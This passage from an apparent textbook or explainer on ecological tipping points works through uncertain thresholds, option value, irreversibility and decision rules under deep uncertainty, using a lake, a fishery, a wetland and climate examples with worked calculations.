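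### Why a date is harder than a warning

Some researchers have tried to calculate when a system will tip, but Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that such dates are too uncertain to predict from historical data. The uncertainty grows quickly in a simple extrapolation.

If the pressure rises steadily towards a tipping point of the kind in the smooth lake equation, α² falls in a straight line, and an analyst can extend that line to zero. If α² is now 0.6 and has been falling by 0.02 a year, the line reaches zero in 30 years. But if the true rate of decline could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03 a year, the date could be anywhere from 20 to 60 years away.

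That range allows only for error in fitting the line, and the line itself may be wrong for several reasons that Du Plessis and colleagues describe. The rise in pressure may slow or reverse, as it would if the town cut its load. A different part of the system may become the slowest to recover, which would bend the trend abruptly. The straight line also holds only near the tipping point, and the analyst does not know whether the lake is near it. A published confidence interval is calculated as if none of these problems applied, and there is no generally accepted way to estimate how likely that is.

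Du Plessis and colleagues recommend forecasting whether a system will tip within a stated period, so that people can later check whether the forecast was right. Even a correct forecast would not show the town how fast the lake will change or what it will be like afterwards, because the recovery rate does not indicate either.

### Current official assessments

The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, written by 160 authors from 23 countries, states without qualification that at 1.4°C of global warming, warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their thermal tipping point and dying back on an unprecedented scale. It is more cautious elsewhere, saying that parts of the polar ice sheets "may" have crossed tipping points and that the Amazon is "at risk" of widespread dieback below 2°C if deforestation continues alongside warming. Corals are also one of the few cases in which Hillebrand's synthesis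 found a threshold-like pattern, so the sceptics' data partly support the report's firmest claim about an ecosystem.

The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* judges with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse. It defines collapse as passing a critical threshold beyond which an ecosystem may have changed irreversibly and can no longer maintain its essential structure or function. However, it explains its confidence by citing evidence that the ecosystems are degrading, and an ecosystem can degrade for a long time without passing such a threshold.

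The UK government sees a "realistic possibility" that South East Asia's coral reefs and the boreal forests will start to collapse from 2030, and rainforests and mangroves from 2050. It has low confidence in this judgement, citing the number of pressures, complex feedbacks and a lack of data, particularly for the Congo. The assessment describes a reasonable worst case for security planners and is explicitly not a scientific report, so 2030 and 2050 are dates to prepare for rather than estimates of where the thresholds lie.

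## Maximising expected utility when a threshold is uncertain

If the town accepts one probability distribution for its lake's threshold, it can work out the best load. Each increase in load brings a sure benefit but slightly raises the chance of losing the clear lake. The town should keep adding load as long as the benefit is larger than the added chance of collapse multiplied by the loss. This rule, the marginal hazard condition, reduces a dispute about caution to comparing two numbers, but the result depends heavily on the distribution and on how bad a collapse would be.

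### The marginal hazard condition

Let F(X) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below a concentration X, and let D be the loss from a cloudy year. A unit of load is worth 1 a year, so once the lake has settled, the town's expected utility in a typical year is

L − D·F(X), where X = (0.1 + L)/0.8

Each unit of load raises the settled concentration by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Expected utility therefore stops rising when

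1 = D × 1.25 × f(X)

Here f(X) is the probability density at X, the chance per unit of concentration that the threshold lies there. The left side is the benefit of one more unit of load, and the right side is the expected loss from the risk that unit adds.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and a cloudy year costs 10. The density is 1/0.6 throughout that range, so expected losses there rise by 10 × 1.25/0.6, or about 20.8, per unit of load. Raising the load by 0.01 would earn the town 0.01 a year but add 0.208 to its expected losses. The town should therefore stop at a load of 0.14, which brings the concentration to 0.3, the lowest value the threshold could have.

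The answer is less strict under the course exercise's estimate, a bell curve centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.138. The probability density is tiny at low concentrations and rises gradually, so the benefit and the expected harm of adding more load become equal at a concentration of about 0.43. The best load is then 0.24, with a roughly 0.4 percent chance of collapse. A town that maximises expected utility will usually accept some risk of collapse, because removing the last of it would mean giving up more benefit than the added safety is worth.

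Meeting the condition does not guarantee an optimum. On a bell curve, it also holds at a concentration of about 1.17, where expected utility is at its lowest. Beyond that point the lake is almost certainly lost, so more pollution does hardly any further harm. The town therefore has to compare its cautious optimum with giving up on the lake. With a loss of 10 a year, giving up would be better only at a load above 10, far more than anyone in the town wants to add.

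These calculations assume that the benefit and the harm last equally long. If a one-year permit could ruin a lake that cannot recover, the town would be weighing one year's benefit against a loss of 10 every year from then on. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those losses are equivalent to a loss of about 200 today, which makes the case for caution much stronger.

### Why more uncertainty can mean less caution

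If the same probability covers a range of width W, the density falls to 1/W. With a loss of 10, each added unit of load then raises the expected loss by 12.5/W. Doubling the width halves this increase, because each step is less likely to cross the threshold. The increase is smaller than the benefit of 1 only when W exceeds 12.5, more than twenty times the range in the course exercise. With a loss of 0.4, the increase is 0.5/W, which is already below 1 at the exercise's width of 0.6.

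Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* similarly argues that when a threshold is uncertain, the best decision may be much the same as if the ecosystem had no sharp threshold. If an environmental manager knows that the threshold is at 0.50, stopping a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents an otherwise certain disaster. If 0.50 is only a best guess with a wide spread around it, the chance of disaster increases gradually, and stopping the same rise lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points.

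One reader replied that someone picking berries near a cliff in fog would sensibly stay well back. Pannell recalculated for a strongly risk-averse manager, and the best intensity of management rose only from 0.75 to 0.80. The reader pointed out that the losses in that calculation were only about one and a half times the benefits, and that losses ten times as large would raise the best intensity much more. The size of the loss also determines the best load for the lake. The table below assumes that the estimate of the threshold is a bell curve centred on 0.8 and that the town has no use for a load above 0.70.

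| Standard deviation of the estimate | Best load if a cloudy year costs 10 | Best load if a cloudy year costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.138 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |

Within this range, a vaguer estimate always calls for a lower load when the loss is large. When the loss is small, it calls for a lower load at first and then a higher one. In either of the last two rows, the town gives up 0.27 a year by cutting the load from 0.70 to 0.43. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the cut lowers the chance of a cloudy lake from 84 to 25 percent, which is worth about 0.30, so the cut is justified. At 0.3, it lowers the chance only from 75 to 32 percent, which is worth 0.21, less than the town gives up.

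Brozović and Schlenker (2007) proved in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management* that the same reversal can occur in a lake that the town manages year after year. In their model, pollution is worth a fixed amount per unit, the harm grows with the square of the concentration, and random inflows can push the lake over the threshold in either direction. They measured caution by how far the town keeps the expected concentration below the level it would choose if it knew which regime the lake would be in.

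Caution has little value if the threshold is so high that the lake is safe, or so low that no affordable cut would restore it. In between, a lower load improves the odds of clear water. As the town becomes less sure where the threshold is, caution may at first increase, because a collapse that once seemed remote now seems possible. But once the threshold could be almost anywhere, there is less reason for caution, because cutting the load by one unit barely changes the odds. Larger random inflows have a similar effect, since the weather then determines the outcome whatever the town does. According to Brozović and Schlenker, two earlier numerical studies of lakes had produced the same pattern, but one did not report it and the other attributed it to the method of calculation.

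Their lake recovers as soon as the phosphorus falls back below the threshold. They expect that hysteresis or an irreversible shift would give the town more reason to hold back, and the first column of loads in the table suggests how much a large loss can matter. Even in their reversible lake, the town should take some precaution if it suspects that a threshold exists, so their result does not justify ignoring a poorly known threshold.

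The result helps explain some policy disputes. In *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), Brozović and Schlenker point out that reducing uncertainty can first increase and then decrease the best level of precaution. One side may therefore demand cuts because the threshold is uncertain, while the other wants to delay costly cuts until research has reduced the uncertainty. Brozović and Schlenker show that the two sides can agree on the economic goals and how the lake works, and differ only in their initial probabilities.

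### When the threat of a shift justifies fishing harder

Pollution causes the collapse in the lake, but a fishery can also collapse from disease or a change in the ocean, regardless of fishing. In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) asked how the best harvest depends on whether fishing affects the chance of a regime shift, and on whether the shift wipes out the fish or only slows their growth.

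In the model, a fleet sells its catch at a constant price and wants the highest present value of its income. If nothing threatens the fishery, the fleet should hold the stock s at the level where

G′(s) = r

G(s) is the stock's natural growth in a year, G′(s) is the extra growth from leaving one more fish in the sea, and r is the discount rate. Below the stock level where G′(s) = r, leaving a fish in the sea yields a higher return than selling it and banking the money, and above that level it yields a lower one. Polasky and colleagues then added a hazard rate λ, the chance per year that the fishery permanently shifts into a worse regime.

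| | Fishing does not affect the chance of a shift | A smaller stock makes a shift more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The shift wipes out the stock | Fish harder | Could go either way |
| The shift slows the stock's growth | No change | Fish less |

If a collapse would wipe out the stock and the fleet cannot affect its likelihood, the condition becomes G′(s) = r + λ. The fleet should catch more fish now because those left in the sea may be worth nothing next year, just as a landowner might cut timber early if fire is likely. If growth is s(1 − s), where 1 is the size of an unfished stock, and the discount rate is 5 percent, the best stock is 0.475 with no risk of collapse and 0.425 with a 10 percent hazard of collapse each year.

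If the shift only slows growth, and again the fleet cannot affect its likelihood, the best stock stays at 0.475. Fish left in the water survive the shift and sell at the same price afterwards, so the fleet loses nothing by waiting to catch them. It should fish for present conditions and adjust if they change.

The advice changes if a larger stock makes a shift less likely, because leaving fish in the sea then protects the fishery as well as adding to its growth. If the shift would only slow growth, this protection always favours fishing less. If the shift would wipe out the stock, the protection has to outweigh the incentive to catch the fish before they are lost. Suppose the hazard falls steadily from 20 percent a year for an almost empty sea to zero for an unfished one. The best stock is then 0.625, well above 0.475. But if the hazard falls only from 11 percent to 9 percent, fishing less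 adds little protection, and the best stock is 0.44.

Earlier economists had mostly studied the total loss of the stock, so they reached no clear answer on whether a threatened resource needs more protection. A lake like the town's belongs in the bottom right of the table, because pollution makes the shift more likely and the shift changes how the lake works without destroying it. However, Polasky and colleagues got their clear results by assuming constant prices, a permanent shift and a manager who learns nothing about the hazard. They expect partial losses of the stock to give intermediate results.

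### How managers who learn can keep tipping a lake

Learning does not always prevent a collapse. In the model of Peterson and colleagues, managers observe a lake every year, update their beliefs and choose the load they then believe is best, yet the lake repeatedly collapses and recovers.

The cause is that the managers can choose between only two models of the lake. In *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning* (Bond and Loomis, 2008), one model assumes that the sediment never releases phosphorus and the other assumes that it always does. The real lake behaves like the first model while it is clear and like the second once it is cloudy, so the managers' data always seem to confirm a model that will fail at the next shift.

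The earlier lake equation can produce such a cycle, with the threshold at 0.6 and a sediment release of 0.25. We assume that the managers' best balance between farming and clean water is a concentration of 0.58. Brozović and Schlenker's solution shows that this target is the same under both models, and only the load needed to reach it differs. To simplify the arithmetic, we also assume that the managers switch completely to whichever model fits the latest surprise, instead of adjusting their probabilities gradually.

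| Year | Model the managers believe | Load they choose | Phosphorus they expect | Phosphorus they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sediment releases nothing | 0.364 | 0.58 | 0.62, after a wet year |
| 2 | The sediment releases nothing | 0.356 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 3 | The sediment always releases phosphorus | 0.064 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | The sediment always releases phosphorus | 0.114 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
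| 5 | The sediment releases nothing | 0.414 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The first-year reading of 0.62 looks like the effect of ordinary weather, but it is above the threshold. The sediment releases phosphorus the next year, and the managers conclude that it always does. They cut the load sharply and the lake clears. The water is then much cleaner than they predicted, so they return to the other model and raise the load again. By year 5 the lake is back at 0.58, which is below the threshold by only half a standard deviation of the yearly inflow. At that level, the next collapse has about a 31 percent chance of starting in any given year.

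Polasky and colleagues say the finding shows that optimal management will typically involve periodic collapse and recovery. Brozović and Schlenker reply that the lake collapses because the model's managers cannot recognise that a threshold exists, not because they maximise utility. The marginal hazard condition supports their reply. The managers give no probability to a threshold anywhere, so the density f is zero in their calculations and extra load seems to carry no risk of a shift. A manager who considered a threshold possible would keep further away from it.

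That reply saves the theory, but it may not help a real manager much, because the calculation doesn't determine which models to include. A manager who does suspect a threshold still has trouble locating it. In simulations by Carpenter, the manager learned little from even fairly risky experiments while the lake stayed clear.

### Losses with no known limit

The town can put a figure on the loss of its lake, and the expected loss cannot exceed that figure, however uncertain the threshold is. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change has no such ceiling, so the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation even if they are very unlikely.

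Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) describes a race in the extreme tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages grow. Probabilities fall exponentially or faster in a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, and more slowly in a fat tail, for instance as a power of the outcome. Weitzman's lecture *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compared two probability curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million under the thin-tailed curve. One could hardly distinguish the two curves from observations near the middle of the range.

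On the fat-tailed curve, the probability density falls roughly as the fourth power of the warming. The expected damage is finite if damage rises with the square of the warming, but has no limit if damage rises with the cube. In the cubic case, each doubling of the highest warming included in the sum adds slightly more than the damage from 3°C of warming. With the thin-tailed curve, the expected damage is finite in both cases.

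Fat tails can arise even when the underlying process has thin ones. An analyst who does not know how wide a bell curve is has to average over many possible widths, and the widest curves contribute most of the probability of extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that learning from data does not remove this effect, because prior knowledge cannot bound the overall damage narrowly enough. Many economic models also assume that the value of one more unit of consumption grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Combined with fat tails, this assumption can make the expected value of protecting them infinite.

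Discounting normally reduces the present value of distant harm. At a 5 percent discount rate, a permanent loss of 10 a year has a present value of 200 if it starts now, but about 17 if it starts in 50 years. Weitzman concluded that uncertainty about catastrophe can easily outweigh this effect, so an economist who argues only about the discount rate may be missing the larger issue.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the conclusion holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the value of the last remaining consumption is unlimited. Taken literally, the second assumption also implies that society would pay almost anything to remove a minute chance of some other disaster that left people with nothing, which no society does. If that value has an upper bound, the expected value of protection is finite even with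 a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on emission cuts than a fat-tailed one, depending on the bound, the damages and people's aversion to risk.

Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but the analyst must still choose the bound. In the example with cubic damages, an analyst who stops counting at 12°C gets a smaller answer than one who stops at 24°C, and nobody has observed either world. Expected utility still gives a definite recommendation, but one that may depend mainly on a cut-off for which there is little evidence.

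Estimates of how tipping points affect climate policy vary widely for similar reasons. Most are estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide and corresponds to the added risk from one more unit of load in the lake. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek calculated in 2016 that the risk of several interacting tipping points raised this cost nearly eightfold, from 15 to 116 dollars a tonne. In 2021, Dietz and colleagues combined published models of eight tipping points and estimated an increase of about 25 percent, with roughly a one in ten chance that the tipping points more than double the cost. Both results justify deeper cuts in emissions than a model without tipping points would, but a carbon tax based on one would be far too high or too low if the other were correct.

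## Option value and the worth of keeping a choice open

A town that sets a low pollution load now can raise it in ten years, when it may know more about its lake. If it sets a high load and ruins the lake, what it learns may come too late to help. Comparing average outcomes using only today's knowledge misses this difference. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that such a comparison favours the irreversible choice too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from being able to learn more before deciding.

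### A wetland that may turn out to be valuable

Suppose a council can build on a wetland now and gain 10. If it keeps the wetland for a few years, it will learn what the wetland is worth as flood protection and habitat. There is a 30 percent chance that the wetland is worth 30, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The council can still build then, but the delay reduces the gain to 8.

If the council expects to learn nothing, keeping the wetland is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9. That is more than the 8 from building later but less than the 10 from building now, so the council builds now. If it expects to learn whether the wetland is valuable, it can wait, then keep a valuable wetland or build on a worthless one. Waiting then yields an average of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6, which is more than 10, so the council should wait. The prospect of learning raises the value of keeping the wetland from 9 to 14.6,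 and the difference of 5.6 is the quasi-option value.

By waiting, the council loses 2 for certain, because building later yields 8 instead of 10. But it gains a 30 percent chance of having a wetland worth 30 instead of a development worth 8. That chance adds 6.6 in expected value, so waiting is better by 4.6.

If K is the value of keeping the wetland, D is the value of building later, and E is an average over the possible states of the world, then:

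quasi-option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this value can never be negative. An informed council can always do what it would have done without the information, so learning cannot lower its average result. The proof does not depend on risk aversion, and the council in the example just averages sums of money.

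Quasi-option value is zero if no possible news would change the decision. If the wetland were certain to be worth at least 12, the council would keep it whatever it learned. Quasi-option value is also zero if the council protects the wetland permanently, because it could not then build if the wetland proved worthless. Permanent protection is worth 9, less than building now. The argument therefore supports delaying the development but not banning it.

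The information may also fail to arrive. If the chance that it arrives is q, waiting is worth 9 + 5.6q, which exceeds 10 when q is above about 18 percent. A council that has commissioned a competent survey probably has better odds than that, but one that is only hoping science will advance may not.

A wider spread of possible values makes waiting more attractive. If the wetland had a 10 percent chance of being worth 90, its average value would still be 9, but the quasi-option value would rise to 7.2. Only the high end of the spread affects the choice between building and waiting. If the wetland's low value were a loss of 5 instead of zero, perhaps because of mosquitoes, waiting would still be worth 14.6, since the council would build in that case anyway. The choice depends on how much the council would regret having built. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes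 this as a "bad-news principle", meaning that the possibility of bad news about irreversible damage is what should affect policy today.

### The same calculation for the lake

The same reasoning applies to the town's choice between a load of 0.20, which is safe at either threshold, and a load of 0.35, which ruins the lake permanently if the threshold is 0.4 rather than 0.6. With a 1 percent chance of the lower threshold, the higher load had the better average result. Now suppose that studies of similar lakes will reveal the threshold in ten years. The table uses a discount rate of 5 percent and ignores the weather and the time the lake takes to settle.

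| Plan | Present value |
|---|---|
| Load of 0.35 from now on | 5.0 |
| Load of 0.20 permanently | 4.0 |
| Load of 0.20 for ten years, then 0.35 without having learned anything | 4.6 |
| Load of 0.20 for ten years, then 0.35 only if the threshold is 0.6 | 5.8 |

The prospect of learning adds 1.2 to the value of starting with the low load, which makes it the better choice. With an answer due in ten years, the town should start with the low load if the chance of the lower threshold exceeds about 0.6 percent, instead of the earlier 1.5 percent. If that chance is 1 percent, starting with the low load is better as long as the answer comes within about 22 years.

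These results still depend on probabilities that the town may not have. Robust decision making does not require a single set of probabilities, and keeping options open is one of its three criteria for a robust policy.

### Other meanings of option value

Economists already used the term "option value" for something else. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod observed that people who are unsure whether they will ever visit a park may still be willing to pay to keep it open. Later economists defined this option value as the most a person would pay for guaranteed access, minus the average benefit the person expects from visiting. It resembles an insurance premium, so it depends on attitudes to risk and can exist even if no one learns anything before deciding.

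Fisher notes that this older option value can be positive or negative. It can be negative for someone who would visit the park only after becoming rich, because that person would have to pay for access even if they stayed poor, when the money would matter more to them. The older option value therefore can't replace a calculation of what decision-makers would learn by waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) defines option value differently. It compares an investment that can be postponed to a financial option, the right to buy something later at a set price. Option value is then what an investor gains from being able to choose now or later instead of now or never. For the wetland, the best result is 14.6 with the chance to wait and 10 without it, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 4.6.

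Fisher argued that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the same as quasi-option value, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they generally differ. Fisher's proof subtracts one best result from another and cancels the terms they share, which works if waiting is the better choice both with and without learning. For the wetland, an uninformed council would build at once, so the terms do not cancel. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the council waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much the council gains from being able to wait and learn.

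Each value needs its own decision rule. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value is enough to justify waiting, but quasi-option value justifies it only if it exceeds the advantage of building now over never building, which is 10 − 9 = 1 for the wetland. Traeger's full rule also counts any gain from the option to build later without learning anything. Here that gain is zero because building later yields 8, less than the 9 from never building.

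Confusing the rules can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose building now yielded 14. Its advantage over never building would be 5, but the quasi-option value would be larger, at 5.6, so waiting would still be better on average. The Dixit–Pindyck value would be only 0.6, and an analyst who mistakenly compared that with 5 would build.

### When protection is also hard to undo

A town that builds a treatment plant to protect its lake cannot get its money back if the lake turns out to have been safe, so it has a reason to delay. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a conflict that arises with pollutants that accumulate. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less today to avoid irreversible damage, but they may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary.

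In the lake example, starting with the low load is better by about 0.8. If the low load required a treatment plant that cost more than that advantage, the town would do better to choose the high load and accept the 1 percent chance of losing the lake. The result would change again if the town could sell the plant or use it for something else.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) works through the conflict with illustrative figures for a pollutant. An economy emits 300,000 tons a year, and each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. Ending the emissions costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. In ten years, the yearly harm per ton will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability, and then stay the same. The discount rate is 4 percent, and 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year.

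Acting now prevents harm with an expected present value of $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost–benefit test. Pindyck compares this with waiting ten years and acting only if the harm turns out to be $30. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs but allows an expected $1.243 billion of extra damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. Small changes to the example can reverse this result.

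| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2 | Act now | $162 million |
| 90 percent of the policy's cost is recoverable after ten years | Act now | $98 million |
| The harm will be either $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | Wait ten years | $506 million |

Slower decay makes the damage harder to reverse, but it also increases the total harm from each ton. This raises the ordinary net benefit of acting now from $0.5 billion to $1 billion, so irreversibility is not the only reason for the change. The refund has no effect unless it covers more than 62.5 percent of the cost, because with a smaller refund the government would keep the policy even if the harm turned out to be low.

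The case for waiting is stronger when the harm could be $0 or $40 than when it could be $10 or $30. A government that waits will act in ten years whether the harm turns out to be $30 or $40, but a government that acts now will regret it more if the harm turns out to be zero than if it is $10. This reasoning depends on damage rising in proportion to the amount of pollutant, so that ten more years of emissions do only limited extra harm. In a lake near a tipping point, those ten years could cause an irreversible collapse.

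When Pindyck reviewed the field in 2006, economists had studied irreversibility in detail for very few environmental problems, with global warming receiving the most attention. In one study, Kolstad calculated the best emissions policy over 20 ten-year periods and found that only the irreversible investment in emission cuts affected that policy. The climate changed slowly enough that people could always correct course by cutting emissions slightly later. Fisher and Narain reached a similar conclusion in 2003 with a two-period model.

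Neither study allowed for a catastrophe. Pindyck cites work by Clarke and Reed in which the risk of a catastrophe justifies cutting pollution if its probability rises strongly enough with the amount of pollutant. If the probability is constant, the risk justifies polluting more now, much as an unavoidable collapse justified heavier fishing in the earlier fishery model. The climate studies that favour delay are therefore weak evidence for delaying action on a lake where more phosphorus makes a collapse more likely.

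### When expecting to learn justifies caution

Building on the wetland affects the future only by removing a choice. Pollution may also do direct harm later, and in that case expecting to learn more can justify either more or less caution now. In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general condition for determining which it justifies. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this condition to a pollutant that accumulates.

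Let J(c, p) be the best average result that people can achieve in the future if they pollute by an amount c today and later hold beliefs p about the harm. The future loss from one more unit of pollution today is −∂J/∂c. Better information can move people's later beliefs further from what they believe now, so those later beliefs are more varied. Under Epstein's condition, if the loss is a convex function of beliefs (its graph curves upward), any improvement in information lowers the best amount of pollution today. If the graph curves downward, any improvement raises it.

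For example, suppose one more unit of pollution today will cause a future loss of 1 if people learn that the lake is robust and 5 if they learn that it is fragile. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected loss is 3. If people remained unsure, moderate precautions might limit the loss to 2. Learning would then raise the expected loss from 2 to 3, which favours polluting less today. But if uncertainty led people to manage the extra pollution badly, with a loss of 4, learning would lower the expected loss to 3, which favours polluting more today.

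Gollier and colleagues make the condition more specific. In their model, people use an amount c₁ of a product now and c₂ later, and a fraction δ of the pollution from the first period remains in the second. If each unit of pollution does harm x, future well-being is

v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

where v is a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. The team asks whether a society that expects better information about x should consume less now than a society that does not. It should do so only if

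P ≥ 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

A measures aversion to risk, and P measures prudence, which is how strongly people respond to a riskier future by saving more today. Better information has two opposing effects. It lets people use the product more efficiently later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future consumption more variable, because they will consume more after good news and less after bad news, and prudent people prepare for this by polluting less today. The condition holds when the second effect outweighs the first.

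For a common family of utility functions, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, where w is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion, so P is at least 2A only if γ is at most 1. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more unit, and better information has no effect on how much to consume now. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and better information makes it optimal to consume more now. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle whether better information should raise or lower consumption now.

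These results assume that people can reverse the pollution if necessary. When Gollier and colleagues added the constraint that the pollutant can disappear only at its natural rate, irreversibility gave people a further reason to consume less in the present. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, replacing no information with the best available reduced present consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 1, better information reduced consumption only when it was good enough for the constraint to matter. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, so better information could either raise or lower consumption.

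The condition P ≥ 2A does not settle every case. Gollier and colleagues show that for utility functions outside a broad standard family, one can always construct a risk for which better information calls for less caution. They also cite a 1997 study by Ulph and Ulph in which irreversibility could lead even a textbook model of global warming to call for higher emissions.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives more support to the original argument. Its analysis and simulations suggest that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, including when the value of information rises with flexibility. But the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In the standard utility functions above, that reluctance corresponds to a high γ, so this exception agrees with the result of Gollier and colleagues. Gollier and Treich's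 later survey, *Option Value and Precaution*, concludes that expected learning provides only a "weak economic basis" for precaution, because other effects can offset the benefit of flexibility.

The objection is strongest when a policymaker is choosing how much of an accumulating pollutant to allow. It is weaker against the wetland calculation, in which the council makes an all-or-nothing choice and averages sums of money. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly found that some conclusions about option value need to change when partial development is possible.

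### When the lake reveals its threshold only under pressure

The lake calculation assumed that the town would learn the threshold from studies elsewhere. If the town has to learn it from its own lake, ten years of monitoring at a low load might leave it almost as uncertain as before. At a load of 0.10, the phosphorus concentration settles at 0.25, which is too far below either possible threshold for the town to estimate the threshold precisely. If the town would learn nothing by waiting and the lower threshold has a 1 percent chance of being the true one, the higher load again has the better average result.

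At a load of 0.20, the concentration settles at 0.375. If the threshold is 0.4, that is close enough for the town to measure it precisely, but also close enough for the weather to tip the lake in about one year in four. A load that would reveal the lower threshold may therefore tip the lake before the town can use the information.

In some models, the prospect of learning can justify emitting more now. Pindyck cites a 1999 study by Kelly and Kolstad in which higher greenhouse gas concentrations reveal more about how the climate and the economy respond. Learning this way is much riskier when crossing a threshold would be irreversible.

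Raising the load in small steps does not solve this problem. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and the town lets the concentration rise by 0.01 at a time. The first step above 0.3 has about a 1.7 percent chance of tipping the lake. If the lake is still clear at 0.6, the town has ruled out half the range, and the next step has about a 3.3 percent chance of tipping it. The risk rises because each safe step rules out lower thresholds, which makes each remaining value more likely.

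The town can learn some things without taking this risk, by studying lakes that have already tipped, taking part in experiments on small lakes that nobody depends on, or asking residents how much they would lose if the water turned cloudy. Quasi-option value is a good reason to hold the load down during this work if the results could change the town's decision.

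## Decision rules that need no single probability distribution

Expected utility and quasi-option value both require a probability for each possible threshold. A town without probabilities it trusts can still choose a load by comparing outcomes alone or by using several probability distributions. Since the 1940s, statisticians and economists have proposed various rules for this, and these rules can lead to different choices even in a very small problem.

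### Comparing outcomes without probabilities

Suppose the lake's threshold may be low, middle or high, and the town is considering three plans with these made-up payoffs:

| Plan | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious load | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Moderate load | −6 | 8 | 8 | −6 | 12 |
| Heavy load | −10 | −8 | 20 | −10 | 16 |

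Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is the rule of choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the cautious plan. The town needs to know only how the outcomes rank, but the choice depends only on each plan's worst outcome. The town would still choose the cautious plan if the moderate one yielded 1.9 at a low threshold and 1,000 at the others. Few people would accept such a choice in every case, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin as a form of precaution only under restrictive conditions.

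Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. A plan's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that state. If the threshold is high, the heavy plan has a payoff of 20 and the cautious plan has a payoff of 2, so the cautious plan has a regret of 18. The moderate plan's regrets are 8, 0 and 12. Its largest regret, 12, is lower than the largest regret of either other plan, so the town chooses it. This rule needs payoffs on a numerical scale because the town has to subtract them.

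A town that gives the three thresholds probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and maximizes expected utility would choose the heavy plan. Its expected utility is 8.4, compared with 5.2 for the moderate plan and 2 for the cautious one. Three reasonable-sounding rules therefore lead to three different plans.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between optimism and pessimism, also in 1951. The town picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives each plan the score

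w × best payoff + (1 − w) × worst payoff

The cautious plan always scores 2, the moderate plan scores 14w − 6 and the heavy plan scores 30w − 10. The cautious plan wins when w is below 0.4, and the heavy plan wins when w is above 0.4. The moderate plan never wins, although it does well at two of the three thresholds. Hurwicz's rule uses only each plan's best and worst outcomes, so the heavy plan's score would not change if its outcome at the middle threshold were 20 instead of −8.

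Hurwicz also showed that this neglect follows from conditions that look harmless, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof. Two of the conditions matter most. The first is that a town that knows nothing about the odds should not care which threshold goes with which payoff. The second is that it should not care whether two thresholds count as one state or two if each plan it is comparing has the same payoff under both.

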